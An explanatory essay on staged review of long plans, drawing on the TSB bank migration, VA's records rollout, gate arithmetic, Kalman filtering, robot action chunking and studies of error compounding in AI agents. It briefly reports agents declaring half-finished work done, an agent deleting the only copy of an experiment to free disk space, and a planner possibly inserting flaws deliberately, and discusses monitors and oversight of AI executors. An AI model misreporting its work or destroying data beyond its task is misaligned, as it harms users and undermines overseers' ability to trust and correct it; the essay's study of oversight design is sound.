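# Reviewing a long plan in stages while it is carried out

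## Approving a plan whole or in stages

Organisations that build power stations, develop drugs or replace computer systems work from plans with hundreds of steps that take years to carry out. Somebody usually has to approve the plan before work begins. This reviewer can approve the whole plan at once, or approve a first run of steps (a stage), let the executor finish it, look at what happened, and only then decide about the next stage. The review between two stages is called a gate. Even with the same plan and reviewer, the two procedures differ in how much the reviewer knows when making each decision.

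One example is TSB, a British retail bank with about 5.2 million customers. In 2015 it still ran on computer systems belonging to its former parent, Lloyds Banking Group. The Spanish bank Sabadell bought TSB that year and wanted to move it to a new version of Sabadell's own platform, which Sabadell's IT subsidiary, SABIS, would build. The Prudential Regulation Authority, Britain's banking supervisor, describes in detail what followed in its *Final Notice* (2022), which explains why it fined TSB.

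TSB's board spent three long sessions on the plan in late 2015. Staff would move the data in seven phases. They would catalogue the data in the Lloyds systems, map it onto the new platform, clean it, write the software to extract and load it, test that software, rehearse the move with small batches of accounts, and transfer everything over one weekend in November 2017.

Suppose a reviewer had to give a single yes or no to all of this in December 2015. The mapping depended on the design of a platform that SABIS would only start building the following April. The rehearsals depended on new data centres. The final weekend depended on all of that, and on SABIS being able to run the result, although it had never managed services from UK subcontractors. To approve the last step, the reviewer would have had to predict the condition in which the earlier steps would leave the bank, because nobody could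 inspect it yet.

The predictions turned out badly. TSB gave up the November date in September 2017 and conceded that the date had rested on "very little information". The main move took place from 20 to 22 April 2018. When TSB (2019) published an independent review of the episode, it said that every account had arrived correct to the penny, but online, telephone and branch services failed. Up to 1.9 million customers could not bank online, some for several weeks, according to the BBC's *TSB lacked common sense before IT meltdown, says report*. The Bank of England announced that two regulators had fined TSB £29.75 million and £18.9 million.

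### The staged loop

The staged procedure is a loop of six actions:

1. The reviewer approves one stage, together with a prediction of its results.
2. The executor carries the stage out.
3. Somebody observes the outcome, using evidence other than the executor's own report.
4. The reviewer compares the outcome with the prediction.
5. The planner revises the rest of the plan to fit what the comparison revealed.
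6. The reviewer decides whether to continue, change, hold, go back or stop.

Product developers use a version of this under the name "stage-gate process".

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals for former members of the armed forces, has twice paused and resumed its switch to a new medical records system. Harris (2025) described the history to Congress in *VA Electronic Health Record Modernization*. The first hospital, in Spokane, switched in October 2020. VA paused in 2021 to fix problems, switched four more sites in 2022, and in April 2023 halted nearly all further launches because clinicians and veterans reported that the system was not meeting expectations. It made an exception for a sixth site, which switched in March 2024. Launches resumed in April 2026, and by November the department had added thirteen sites and planned 26 more for 2027, according to GAO's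 *VA Electronic Health Record Modernization*, testimony from Congress's auditors.

MeriTalk's *VA Completes 2026 EHR Rollout With Cleveland, Anchorage Deployments* (2026) reports that VA attributes the faster pace to repairs at the six original sites, a standard system in place of local variants, a single decision-making council and extra deployment staff. If that is right, the early stages changed the later ones, which is the purpose of the fifth action. But this is the department's own explanation, and GAO still counted 11 of its 18 recommendations as not fully implemented.

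When VA called a halt, about 3 percent of its planned sites (five of roughly 170) had the new system. TSB, by contrast, had moved all its customers to an unproven platform in one weekend. Staging limited how many people were exposed to VA's new system, but it did much less to protect the budget. By early 2025, with six sites live, the department had committed about $13.84 billion to the programme, according to Harris.

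TSB says that it, too, worked in stages. It moved cash machines, card payments, mortgages and the mobile app first, and says its board took account of how well they had performed. The Prudential Regulation Authority interpreted these early moves differently. Some had caused outages, breaches of service agreements and slow recoveries, and TSB had reassured itself that the platform would have matured by the time of the main move. On the regulator's account, then, TSB carried out stages and observed the results, but did not treat poor results as a reason against taking the next step. It had also left most of the risk in the last stage.

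### Three sources of error

The first source is a flaw in the plan, meaning a step that would fail or carry needless danger even if everyone executed it perfectly and conditions were as the planner expected. TSB's planners fixed the end date and fitted the work backwards from it. They also chose to move nearly all the customer data in a single irreversible step. A reader could have found both flaws in December 2015, and to some extent the directors did. Their minutes record the worry that TSB might give up its fallback, find the new platform unworkable and have no systems at all. Reading the plan is a good way to find such flaws, provided the reader knows enough to recognise them.

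A sound step can still be carried out badly. TSB's two new data centres had the same specification so that one could carry on if the other failed. But the builders configured them differently in some areas, which TSB names as a key cause of the disruption. No reader of the plan could have caught the fault, because the specification was correct. Load tests across both centres might have caught it, and the plan included them. In the weeks before the move, however, SABIS proposed testing only one centre, and TSB's IT function agreed informally, without documenting or escalating the decision.

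A plan can also rest on a wrong or outdated picture of the world. TSB had identified 22 risks to the programme by December 2016, and the list never changed afterwards. It did not explicitly mention SABIS's inexperience with UK subcontractors. TSB's telephone lines and branches also had too little capacity for the customers who turned to them when the app failed. Someone reading the plan in 2015 could have caught part of this by asking what SABIS had run before, but could not have learned that SABIS's system for managing its suppliers would still be incomplete in February 2018. A picture that is accurate at approval becomes outdated as the work proceeds, and this affects the longest plans most.

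Observation after a stage can reveal all three kinds of error. They can cause the same problem, such as a customer being unable to log in, but each needs a different repair. If the plan is flawed, it needs to be rewritten. If a step was carried out badly, it needs to be redone, but the plan can stay as it is. If the planner relied on outdated information, the planner has to recheck every later step that depended on it.

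### Open and closed loops

Engineers call execution open-loop when the steps are fixed beforehand. A toaster on a timer works this way, heating for two minutes whether the bread is frozen or already brown. In closed-loop execution, later steps depend on what earlier ones did. A cook who watches the bread and stops when it has browned is working closed-loop, and will do better than the toaster with unfamiliar bread.

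Computer scientists have argued about this for decades. In a doctoral thesis on everyday activity, Agre (1988) criticised theories that treated action as building and running program-like plans. He wrote that they left contingency and improvisation at the margins, which led to "grossly impractical technical proposals". His alternative put improvisation at the centre. Staged review is more conservative because it keeps the plan and adds points at which the plan can change in response to events.

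A staged plan usually mixes open-loop and closed-loop work. The executor may follow fixed steps within a stage, then use the results at the gate to adjust what comes next. After a single approval, an executor can still adjust to events throughout without consulting the reviewer, as TSB's IT function did when it dropped the second data centre from the load tests. With staging, the reviewer also sees the outcomes and has a say in the response.

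A plan can be reviewed in pieces without being carried out in stages. Between 10 and 22 April 2018, TSB's board, a sub-committee and an executive team took five decisions on the main move, with a 972-page readiness memo as a central document. Four of the five came before the transfer had begun, so they could not draw on how the platform behaved with the bank's customers on it. The extra approvals therefore added little of the evidence that mattered.

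Testing in simulation produces new evidence, but about a stand-in for the real system. TSB counted nine successful dress rehearsals and early transitions, plus a pilot with more than 1,600 employees. The pilot had about one tester for every 3,000 customers, too few to reveal much about heavy traffic. The load tests ran on one data centre, but the live system used two. A test is informative to the extent that the stand-in resembles the real system, and somebody has to judge that resemblance in advance.

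Tests and stages work well together. Computer Weekly quotes IBM's description of a similar bank migration, in which the team ran several trial migrations, rolled them back and repaired the faults. It then opened the live service to members of the programme, to staff, to selected groups of customers and finally to everyone. TSB decided against a gradual move because moving in stages between platforms run by two different companies would have been difficult and costly, it believed that Lloyds would resist, and customers might have lost the single view of their accounts. A reviewer who insists on stages has to be willing to accept these drawbacks.

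### Drexler's open agency model

In 2023 Eric Drexler, at the University of Oxford, proposed a similar division of labour for AI systems, which he called the open agency model. People supply a goal as a prompt, an instruction for a bounded task. Generative models propose many different plans, most of which go unused. Separate critics compare the plans and help people choose. Other systems carry out the chosen plan in small increments, within a budget and a schedule. Independent monitors evaluate the results, and the plan is revised based on what they find.

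Drexler offered this model as an alternative to the picture of AI as one powerful agent that has its own goals, plans out of sight and then acts. He thought it suited work such as building a factory or developing a drug, but accepted that a single agent may be fine for driving a car. The model describes roles, and one very capable system could in principle fill several or all of them.

The two checks in the model catch different errors. Critics compare plans before anyone acts, so they can find flaws in the plans but not a misconfigured data centre or a supplier who falls behind two years later. Monitors have to catch those problems, and they can only help if the actions come in steps small enough that some of the plan can still be revised.

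Drexler argues that separate roles, incremental actions and greater transparency make imperfect alignment techniques (methods for getting AI systems to do what people intend) more effective and their failures less catastrophic. His argument is about design, and he reports no experiment. One could also impose a budget, a deadline and gates on a single agent, so it is unclear how much of the benefit comes from separating roles. The case for separation seems strongest at the observation step, because an executor that grades its own work has an incentive to grade it favorably. Even there, a monitor built on the same model as the planner may miss the same problems.

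Staging matters most when the planner is more capable than the reviewer. To check a plan in advance, the reviewer has to repeat the planner's forecasting step by step. A reviewer who forecasts less well than the planner will probably miss the errors the planner missed, and is even less likely to catch one the planner put there deliberately. Seeing whether a finished step has worked often takes less skill. At TSB, it took a specialist to judge whether testing only one of two data centres was safe, and the bank's specialists regarded the question as purely technical, but any customer could tell that the app would not open.

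A model that plans well can still be unreliable over a long task. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on AI agents, describes models that solve very hard problems in one pass, yet lose track of earlier decisions over a long task, drift from the goal or declare a half-finished job done. It also cites evidence that models do not reliably correct their own reasoning without an external check. An agent's statement that a stage went well is therefore a poor substitute for inspecting the work.

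### Two assumptions

All of this assumes that bad outcomes become visible in time, which they did not at VA's first hospital. The new system sent thousands of orders for medical care to an "unknown queue" that clinicians could not readily see, without alerting them, according to VA OIG (2022), the department's inspector general. A patient safety team visited in May 2021, seven months after the launch. Reviewers eventually identified 149 adverse events for patients, two of which involved major harm. In June 2022 the official in charge told the inspectors that work on the queue was complete, but VA OIG reported that the inspectors' own check that morning contradicted this. By the end of that month VA had switched on the system at four more sites.

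The evidence from the 2026 launches is also in dispute. VA's deputy secretary, Paul Lawrence, said in November that there had been "no critical patient safety issues" since the restart, according to MeriTalk's *VA Deputy Says EHRM Is Working and Back on Track* (2026). In News 5 Cleveland's *Modernized record system debuts at Cleveland VA as critics raise concerns*, a nurse who coordinates referrals at the Ann Arbor hospital described missing patient information and a backlog of more than 20,000 referrals, and Lawrence dismissed the critics as luddites. VA's own figures show the first four hospitals of 2026 generally meeting their targets, but GAO reported that VA's user survey was still incomplete in November, with the next launches due in January. Independent evidence would help settle the matter, but Harris told Congress in December 2025 that VA had no plans for an independent assessment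 of the system in use.

The other assumption is that people can still act once they see the bad outcome. VA could halt in 2023 because most of its hospitals were still on the old records system. TSB, by contrast, gave up its fallback option when its board approved the formal notice to Lloyds on 10 April 2018. Once the data had moved, a return to the old platform was "essentially impossible", according to the Prudential Regulation Authority. By Monday 23 April the directors had the evidence about the live platform that they had lacked a week earlier, but it was too late to go back to the old one.

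## What observed outcomes correct and what they leave uncertain

TSB's directors learned how the new platform behaved only after they had given up the old one. A short calculation shows how much difference evidence can make when it arrives in time.

Suppose a plan has 60 steps, and each step has a 1% chance of containing a damaging flaw. Without any checks during execution, the plan finishes cleanly only if all 60 steps are sound. The probability of that is 0.99⁶⁰, or about 55%.

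Suppose the reviewer divides the plan into six stages of ten steps, with a gate after each stage that finds and repairs 90% of the flaws. Each step has a 1% chance of containing a flaw, and the gate has a 10% chance of missing it, so about one step in a thousand leaves a lasting flaw. The probability that no flaw remains at the end is 0.999⁶⁰, or about 94%. Without gates, the planner would have to make a tenth as many mistakes to reach the same probability.

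The benefit depends heavily on how good the gates are:

| Share of flaws that the gates find and repair | Chance of finishing with no flaw |
|---|---|
| 0% | 55% |
| 30% | 66% |
| 50% | 74% |
| 90% | 94% |
| 99% | 99% |

A ten-step stage has roughly a 10% chance of containing a flaw before it reaches a gate. If the gate finds and repairs 90% of flaws, that chance falls to about 1%. The remaining 1% is part of the reviewer's residual uncertainty, which is what the reviewer still does not know after seeing the outcome.

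### What the 94% assumes

The calculation makes five assumptions:

- Flaws are independent, so a flaw in one step does not make a flaw in another step likelier.
- Gates find 90% of flaws, whatever kind of flaw it is and however long the stage.
- The executor can repair every flaw that a gate finds, without adding a new one.
- A flaw does no harm before the gate.
- The last stage has a gate after it, like the others.

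Without a gate after the last stage, ten steps go unchecked and the 94% drops to 86%. It drops further if most of the risk is in the last stage, as it was at TSB.

Flaws in real work also tend to come in groups. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied 2,518 runs by AI agents, language models that carry out a task by issuing commands and reading the results. The agents repaired software, operated computers through a terminal or analysed biological data, and two people independently marked the first mistake in each run. In the software runs, 3.0% of the steps that followed a correct step were wrong, compared with 40.4% of those that followed a wrong one. In the terminal runs, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%.

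Some of that gap may arise because harder tasks produce more errors. But Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) found in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that seeing their own earlier mistakes in the context directly led models to make more. Larger models still had this problem, though letting models reason before answering helped.

Suppose that, in the example, a step has a 40% chance of a flaw whenever the step before it was flawed. The unchecked plan still has a 55% chance of being clean, because the odds don't change until the first flaw occurs. But the average number of flaws rises from 0.6 to almost 1, and the gates have to catch every one of them, so the staged plan's chance of ending up clean falls from 94% to about 91%. A reviewer might do better if finding one flaw leads to a closer look at the steps around it.

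Dependence can also have the opposite effect. If all the risk came from a single shared assumption with a 1% chance of being wrong, the unchecked plan would have a 1% chance of being ruined and would otherwise be entirely sound.

The 90% catch rate is high for reviewers that only read an agent's log. Rahman and colleagues asked six AI models to point to the first mistake in a run, and the best of them succeeded in 26.8% of software runs and 32.3% of terminal runs. Gates that caught flaws at those rates would raise the 55% only to between 64% and 67%. A gate's task is easier in some ways, because it can test the result directly and does not need to identify the exact step. A small model the researchers trained for this task beat all six, so the catch rate can improve. The rate may fall as stages get longer. In *AgentProcessBench* (2026), models were 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate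 at finding the first error in the longest quarter of runs.

The example gives the reviewer only one chance to find each flaw. If the reviewer also rechecked all the earlier stages at every gate, and each check had an independent 90% chance of success, the 94% would rise to 99%. But a second check that uses the same method will tend to miss whatever the first one missed, so rechecking this way adds very little.

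Finding a flaw does not mean the executor can repair it. If gates find 90% of flaws but the executor can repair only half of those, the 94% falls to 72%. When a flaw can't be repaired, the reviewer can still stop the work, which may prevent harm but leaves the plan unfinished. Rollback alone is often not enough to repair a flaw. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, examined 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents and judged that restoring the agent's earlier state would have been enough in 35 of them. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the task description or the stopping rule. An agent restored to its earlier state would have repeated the fault, so someone needed to rewrite the plan.

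Finally, gates cannot prevent harm done before they take place. If every flaw does its damage immediately, the chance of getting through without damage is 55%, however good the gates are. Gates can still shorten how long a flaw goes on doing harm. In the example, a flaw that a gate catches has been in place for an average of 4.5 further steps, compared with 29.5 in a plan that nobody checks until the end.

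### Errors that persist in agent runs

In the example, an uncaught flaw stays until the end. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) reports something similar in AI agents, based on 10,664 runs by nine models on four artificial tasks. In three tasks, the model followed a series of instructions, such as updating account balances or editing a short string. In the fourth, it traced a hidden chain by inspecting one link at a time. A simulator checked the answers, so the scores did not depend on anyone's judgement.

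Success declined as the number of steps grew. In 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, the decline fitted a curve in which each step multiplies the chance of success by a constant, as in 0.99⁶⁰. On the chain task, seven of the nine models succeeded every time with two links, but none succeeded more than a third of the time with sixteen. In the longer runs, accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last third. Agents rarely recovered after making an error, and Mittal describes errors as "absorbing states that propagate silently".

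This evidence is suggestive but has several weaknesses. Part of the persistence comes from the tasks, since one wrong edit to a string spoils every later version of it. The reported scores measure accuracy, so the claim that errors spread silently is mostly an inference. Mittal is the only author, and several of the models, such as GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku, were old by 2026. The paper's projections also do not follow from its formula. For eight steps at 61% reliability per step, the paper projects 42% success, but 0.61⁸ is about 2%.

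Rahman and colleagues looked more directly at whether agents notice their mistakes. Among runs with at least one mistake, the agent failed to solve the task in 69.5% and never acknowledged its first mistake in 38.5%. In 84.1% of the failed software and terminal runs, the final step looked correct on its own, so a reviewer who read only the end of the log would usually have seen nothing wrong.

Feedback from outside the agent seems to matter a great deal. Agents repairing software overlooked their mistakes in 76% of cases but still solved the task 72% of the time, because failing tests and error messages exposed the problem. Agents working in a terminal usually noticed their mistakes but solved the task only 19% of the time. Rahman and colleagues attribute this to poorer feedback, although the tasks also differed in other ways.

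Evidence also helps only if someone uses it. In 68 of the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, but agents acted on it in only seven. When agents did respond to a problem, typically by making a new plan, they changed the next action but kept the underlying false belief. No response fully removed the error. Wang and colleagues used an AI model to annotate the runs. In 52 of the 88 runs with human labels, the model placed the origin of the error within one step of the mistake people had marked as decisive. But they report no human check of the model's judgements about whether agents used the evidence. They also studied only failed runs, so their figures don't show how often agents use such evidence to rescue a run.

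The errors often start early. Wang and colleagues placed the typical origin 18% of the way through a run. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined a separate set of 1,794 coding runs and found that failures typically began within the first few steps and often stayed hidden until the run could no longer recover. A review that waits for the final result would come too late for many of these runs.

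### Uncertainty about where things stand

A plan can drift from its predictions even when every step is sound. For example, when a ship's navigator estimates its position from speed and heading alone, each hour adds a small random error. If each hour's error has a variance (average squared error) of 1 square kilometre and the errors are independent, their variances add up. After 60 hours the variance is 60, and the typical error is its square root, about 7.7 km.

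The navigator now takes a position reading every ten hours, and each reading has its own error, with variance R. If the navigator's estimate has variance P, the best way to combine the two is a weighted average that gives more weight to the more accurate one. The reading gets a weight of P/(P + R), and the combined estimate has a variance of PR/(P + R).

With R = 1, the first reading reduces the variance from 10 to 10/11, or about 0.91. Ten hours later the variance has grown to 10.91, and the second reading reduces it to about 0.92. The pattern then repeats almost exactly, so the variance never exceeds about 11 and the typical error about 3.3 km.

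These readings reduce the variance, but they cannot bring it to zero unless the instrument is perfect, and the variance starts to grow again in the next hour. When the old estimate is poor, the new one is only about as good as the instrument. With R = 10 instead of 1, the variance peaks at about 16 and falls to about 6 after each reading.

The navigator also has to know how accurate the instrument is. If its error variance is 10 but the navigator believes it is 1, the navigator will trust the first reading too much and think the variance of the estimate has fallen to 0.91, when it is really about 8.3. A reviewer who mistakes a rough indicator for a precise one will likewise approve the next stage with too much confidence.

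The formula also holds only if errors are random and partly cancel. If a current pushes the ship 1 km in the same direction every hour and the navigator does not know about it, the estimate is off by 60 km after 60 hours. A good reading gives only the ship's position. Someone still has to steer the ship back on course, and the correction can introduce new errors.

### Deviations that grow by themselves

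Some deviations make themselves worse. If a clinic falls behind with its referrals, patients ring to ask what has happened, and the staff who answer the phone have less time for referrals. Engineers call a system unstable if a small deviation grows this way when left alone.

Suppose a deviation grows by 20% per step. It would be about 6 times its original size after ten steps and about 56,000 times after sixty, though most real systems would break or reach some limit long before that. A gate after every ten steps can keep the deviation under control only if each correction removes more than about 84% of it. If each correction removes 90%, the deviation shrinks from one gate to the next, but at 80% it is about 24% larger at each gate than at the one before.

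A reviewer may also get no observation, because a report is late or somebody skips a check. In *Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations* (2004), Sinopoli, Schenato and colleagues worked out how many missed observations an estimate can tolerate. A Kalman filter is a standard method for tracking a changing quantity with noisy measurements, and it combines estimates as the ship's navigator does. They considered a wireless sensor network in which each measurement arrives with a fixed probability, independently of the others.

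They proved that an unstable system has a critical arrival rate for measurements. The expected squared error stays bounded if the arrival rate is above this value, and otherwise it can grow without limit. If a single quantity multiplies by a at each step, the critical rate is 1 − 1/a². Each missed measurement multiplies the squared error by at least a², so the error from long gaps can dominate the average even though such gaps are rare. The average stays finite only if the probability of a miss, multiplied by a², is less than 1.

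With growth of 20% per step, a is 1.2 and the critical rate is about 31%. Sinopoli and colleagues simulated a system with a critical rate of 36% and found that raising the arrival rate from just below that rate to just above it reduced the error by about three orders of magnitude.

For gates ten steps apart, the formula gives a much higher critical rate, about 97%, because the deviation grows about sixfold between gates. If the reviewer failed to get a usable observation at even one gate in twenty, at random, the expected squared error would grow without limit.

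This threshold applies to random losses. If a gate reliably takes place every ten steps, no gap is longer than that, so the uncertainty stays bounded, although the bound may be high. With 20% growth and the other numbers unchanged from the ship example, the variance peaks at about 123 instead of 11. *Geometric remarks on Kalman filtering with intermittent observations* (2009) shows that the threshold for the expected absolute error differs from the one for the expected squared error. The exact percentage therefore matters less than the point that a few missed reviews can do far more damage in an unstable system than in a stable one.

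### What an outcome does not reset

An observation reduces uncertainty only about what it measures and anything closely connected with it. The theorem of Sinopoli and colleagues requires measurements that can detect every unstable part of the system. If no measurement reflects a growing quantity, taking more measurements of something else will not help. TSB's accounts were correct to the penny while customers could not access them. Rahman and colleagues describe a run in which an agent building a project ran out of disk space and cleared the largest directory it could find. The run passed its test, but the directory had held the only copy of a long-running experiment.

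Observation also fails to reveal an error when the same faulty measurement guides the work and checks it. Telescope makers shape a mirror in stages, testing its surface, polishing away the errors and testing again. Perkin-Elmer, which made the Hubble Space Telescope's main mirror, relied on a single device for these tests, and one of its lenses was 1.3 mm out of position. Each round of polishing therefore brought the mirror closer to the wrong shape. The final error was ten times the permitted amount, according to NASA's *The Hubble Space Telescope Optical Systems Failure Report* (1990).

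More readings from the device used to test Hubble's mirror would not have revealed the flaw, because they would all have contained the same error. Two other optical tests revealed it, but staff decided that those tests were wrong. An independent test is useful only if the reviewer is willing to believe it when it disagrees with the main one. Perkin-Elmer finished polishing the mirror in 1981, and NASA discovered the problem in 1990, after launch. Astronauts installed corrective optics in December 1993, according to NASA's *Hubble's Mirror Flaw*.

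A wrong goal can go unnoticed through any number of successful stages, because the reviewer compares each outcome with a prediction based on that goal. In about a fifth of the 59 runs that Wang and colleagues examined from one agent system, the managing agent gave its team a garbled or substituted version of the question, and the other agents never saw the original. A checker who compares the team's answer with that version may well approve it. To catch the error, the checker has to go back to the original request or to the person who made it.

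Flaws in later steps remain as well. In the 60-step example, flaws are independent, so even after three perfect stages, the remaining 30 steps still have only a 74% chance of all being sound if nobody checks them. In practice, the reviewer can learn something about the planner from good results, but perhaps less than one would expect. Suppose the reviewer thinks the planner is equally likely to make mistakes in 0.1% of steps or in 2%. Ten sound steps raise the probability of the lower error rate from 50% to only 55%, and thirty raise it to 64%.

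Early results can also mislead when errors build up at different speeds. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) had 19 models edit documents from 52 professional fields. They followed each edit with an instruction to reverse it, so a perfect model would have restored the original document. Even the three best models had corrupted about a quarter of the content, on average, after 20 edits. After two edits, GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 had almost the same scores for preserving the documents, 91.5% and 91.1%. After 20, GPT-5 had fallen to 48.3% and Kimi K2.5 to 64.1%.

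## When re-planning after each observation adds error

Extra position readings could only help the ship's navigator, who gave each one the right weight and did nothing else with it. Most planners also act on what they observe, and the new action may be worse than the one they had already planned. Robotics is a good way to test how much this matters, because a researcher can change only how often a robot uses its cameras and count how often it succeeds.

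### Drifting away from the examples

Many robots learn by imitation. A person demonstrates a task, and a program called a policy learns to predict what the person would do in each situation. A weakness of this method is that the policy's own actions determine which situations come next. If a car steered by the policy drifts towards the verge, the camera shows a view that is missing from the demonstrations, because the human driver never drifted. The policy is then more likely to make another mistake. Ross and Bagnell (2010) analysed this weakness in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* and showed that the total error can grow with the square of the task's length.

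Suppose a policy has a 0.1% chance of going wrong at each step and never recovers after that. On average it will take about 1.8 wrong steps in a 60-step task and about 7 in a 120-step task, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the number of wrong steps.

One remedy was to add feedback during training. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) introduced a method in which the policy attempts the task, an expert supplies the right action for each situation it reached, and the policy trains again on the enlarged set of examples. This method beat earlier ones at steering in a racing game and playing Super Mario Bros., but it needs an expert who can keep supplying the right actions during training.

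The problem can be worse for robots, whose actions are continuous quantities such as joint movements. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proved that errors in such actions can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in systems that look easy to control. With discrete choices, such as the next word in a text, errors grow at most polynomially.

### Acting without looking

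Most leading robot policies now use action chunking. The policy predicts a short sequence of actions from one observation, and the robot carries out some or all of them before the policy receives another. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best systems go as long as half a second to a second between observations. The robot cannot react to anything during that time, but it usually succeeds more often than one that chooses each action from a new observation.

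Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) gave a mathematical explanation in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*. They proved that sufficiently long chunks of actions prevent exponential error growth in a system that is stable without correction. A system is stable in this sense if, when two copies of it start in slightly different states and receive the same actions, the gap between them after t steps is at most Cρᵗ times the original gap, where C is a constant and ρ is less than 1. The effect of a single wrong action fades in the same way.

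Feedback can make a stable system unstable. Suppose a deviation halves at every step if left alone, and a controller overcorrects by subtracting 1.7 times the deviation it has just measured. Each step then multiplies the deviation by −1.2, so it changes sign and grows by 20%. If the controller acts only once every ten steps, the deviation shrinks to about 0.2% of its size in that time, because it halves in each of the nine steps without a correction.

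Chunking loses this guarantee if deviations can grow by themselves. In the worst case, no method that learns only from ordinary demonstrations can then keep them from growing exponentially. Zhang and colleagues address this by disturbing the expert's actions during the demonstrations, so that the examples include recoveries.

### Competing explanations

Chunking makes a robot choose actions less often, but it also makes the robot act on older information. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, separated these effects by testing delayed policies, which choose a new action at every step but base it on an observation from several steps earlier. They measured success rates on simulated tasks:

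| Benchmark | New action at each step | Chunked | Delayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Libero-90 | 68.9% | 89.2% | 94.0% |
| Libero-10 | 19.8% | 88.7% | 86.8% |
| Robomimic Transport | 3.3% | 12.6% | 7.9% |
| Robomimic Tool Hang | 28.0% | 75.2% | 51.6% |

Delay alone recovered nearly all of the gain, or more than all of it, on the two Libero benchmarks and about half of it on the two Robomimic tasks. Choosing the delay at random at each step raised the Tool Hang figure to 71.8%. Lazzati and colleagues attribute this increase to combining predictions from observations of different ages.

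An older observation can help because it predates some of the policy's own errors, so it looks more like the demonstrations. In Lazzati and colleagues' worst-case analysis, error over H steps can grow in proportion to 2ᴴ if the policy re-plans at every step, but no faster than (k + 1)ᴴᐟᵏ if it plans in chunks of k steps or uses observations delayed by k steps. For 60 steps and k = 10, those factors are about 10¹⁸ and 1.8 million. The comparison assumes the policy can predict the later actions as accurately as the next one.

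Old observations also help a policy predict human habits. People opening a drawer tend to pause when they reach the handle, and nothing in view changes during the pause. The current image alone therefore doesn't show whether the pause has just begun or should already be over. An image from before the pause makes the timing easier to predict.

In *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, Park and Levine (2026) used a program that could generate unlimited humanlike demonstrations to test whether more data would solve the problem. On two tasks, policies that re-planned at every step still failed almost completely, while policies that committed to 25 actions (half a second) did well. On one of the tasks, a policy with a random delay of up to nine steps recovered much of the gain. When Park and Levine changed the demonstrations so that actions no longer depended on what came before, the gap between committing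 to several actions and re-planning at every step shrank but did not disappear.

Zeng and colleagues argue that long runs without observation mainly make up for a policy's short memory. When the demonstrators' actions depended only on the current situation, the policy that re-planned most often usually did best. Frequent re-planning was also best with humanlike demonstrators when policies had enough memory. Park and Levine found instead that adding memory could reduce success, even when it made the policy fit the demonstrations better. Zeng and colleagues designed their policy to handle long histories, which may explain some of the difference.

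The remedy depends on why the planner fails. If it forgets what has happened, it needs a better record. If it overreacts, it might do better with fewer chances to change course, and a better record would not necessarily help.

### With and without correction

Goyal (2026), in *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, measured what happens to an error after it occurs. The experiment added a small error to one action of a simulated robot, then compared the robot's path with the path it would otherwise have taken. In one version the robot carried out the remaining actions as planned, and in the other the policy re-planned at every step. Leaving aside cases where the measurements were too small or too uncertain to classify, there are four possible combinations:

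| | Deviation shrinks with re-planning | Deviation grows with re-planning |
|---|---|---|
| Deviation shrinks if left alone | Little reason to shorten runs | Longer runs may avoid growth caused by re-planning |
| Deviation grows if left alone | Shorter runs help | Shorter runs alone do not solve the problem |

Shorter runs have a clear advantage only in the bottom-left case, where deviations grow if left alone but the planner can correct them. In the bottom-right case, where deviations grow and the planner can't correct them, the planner has to get better at recovering or someone else has to take over.

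Across twelve tasks, Goyal could not classify most of the states. In the rest, deviations grew more often than they shrank, and re-planning rarely turned growth into clear shrinkage. The tested robots were therefore seldom clearly in the stable condition that Zhang and colleagues' proof requires, which casts doubt on stability as a full explanation of chunking's success. The measured rates also depended on how long Goyal tracked each deviation. Much of the growth came in the first few steps, so short measurements could exaggerate it.

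### Language models and their own mistakes

Feedback can also do harm because language models tend to make more mistakes after seeing their own. Sinha and colleagues call this tendency self-conditioning. To test it, they gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word. At each turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The researchers then rewrote the history so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong, and measured accuracy at the 100th turn.

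Even models with more than 200 billion parameters got worse as the share of wrong answers in their history rose, though they were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history had no errors. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering were unaffected, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their reasoning did not refer back to those answers.

Showing the other models only the most recent turns also helped, but this only works when the model doesn't need the older ones. When asked to recheck their totals, some Gemma models improved at first but ran out of context sooner, and the Qwen3 reasoning models sometimes made new arithmetic errors.

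Sinha and colleagues also looked through failed runs from three more realistic agent benchmarks. They judged that about 20% of failures on GAIA, 33% on WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld resembled self-conditioning. These are rough estimates because it is often hard to tell which step in a run was wrong and why.

Later studies found that models can repeat mistakes they have seen. In *Pigeonholing* (2026), seven models answered difficult science questions after seeing wrong answers, and more than 75% of the wrong answers they gave repeated one they had seen. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) reports that small models can become more likely to repeat a command after seeing it fail. An error message that quoted the failed command roughly doubled the likelihood of repetition, and a second failure of the same command increased the effect about 28-fold.

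The problem also occurs in ordinary conversations. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) tested GPT-5.2 on 150 of them, and another model judged that it relied too heavily on its earlier replies in about 14% of turns. Most often it stuck to an earlier answer after the user had asked for something different. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026) reports that omitting the model's earlier replies recovers much of the accuracy lost in this way.

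Not every long task goes wrong. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) reports a test in which a model ran a checksum algorithm through 196 tool calls, each dependent on earlier ones, and presents the result as evidence that compounding errors are less of a problem than pessimists think.

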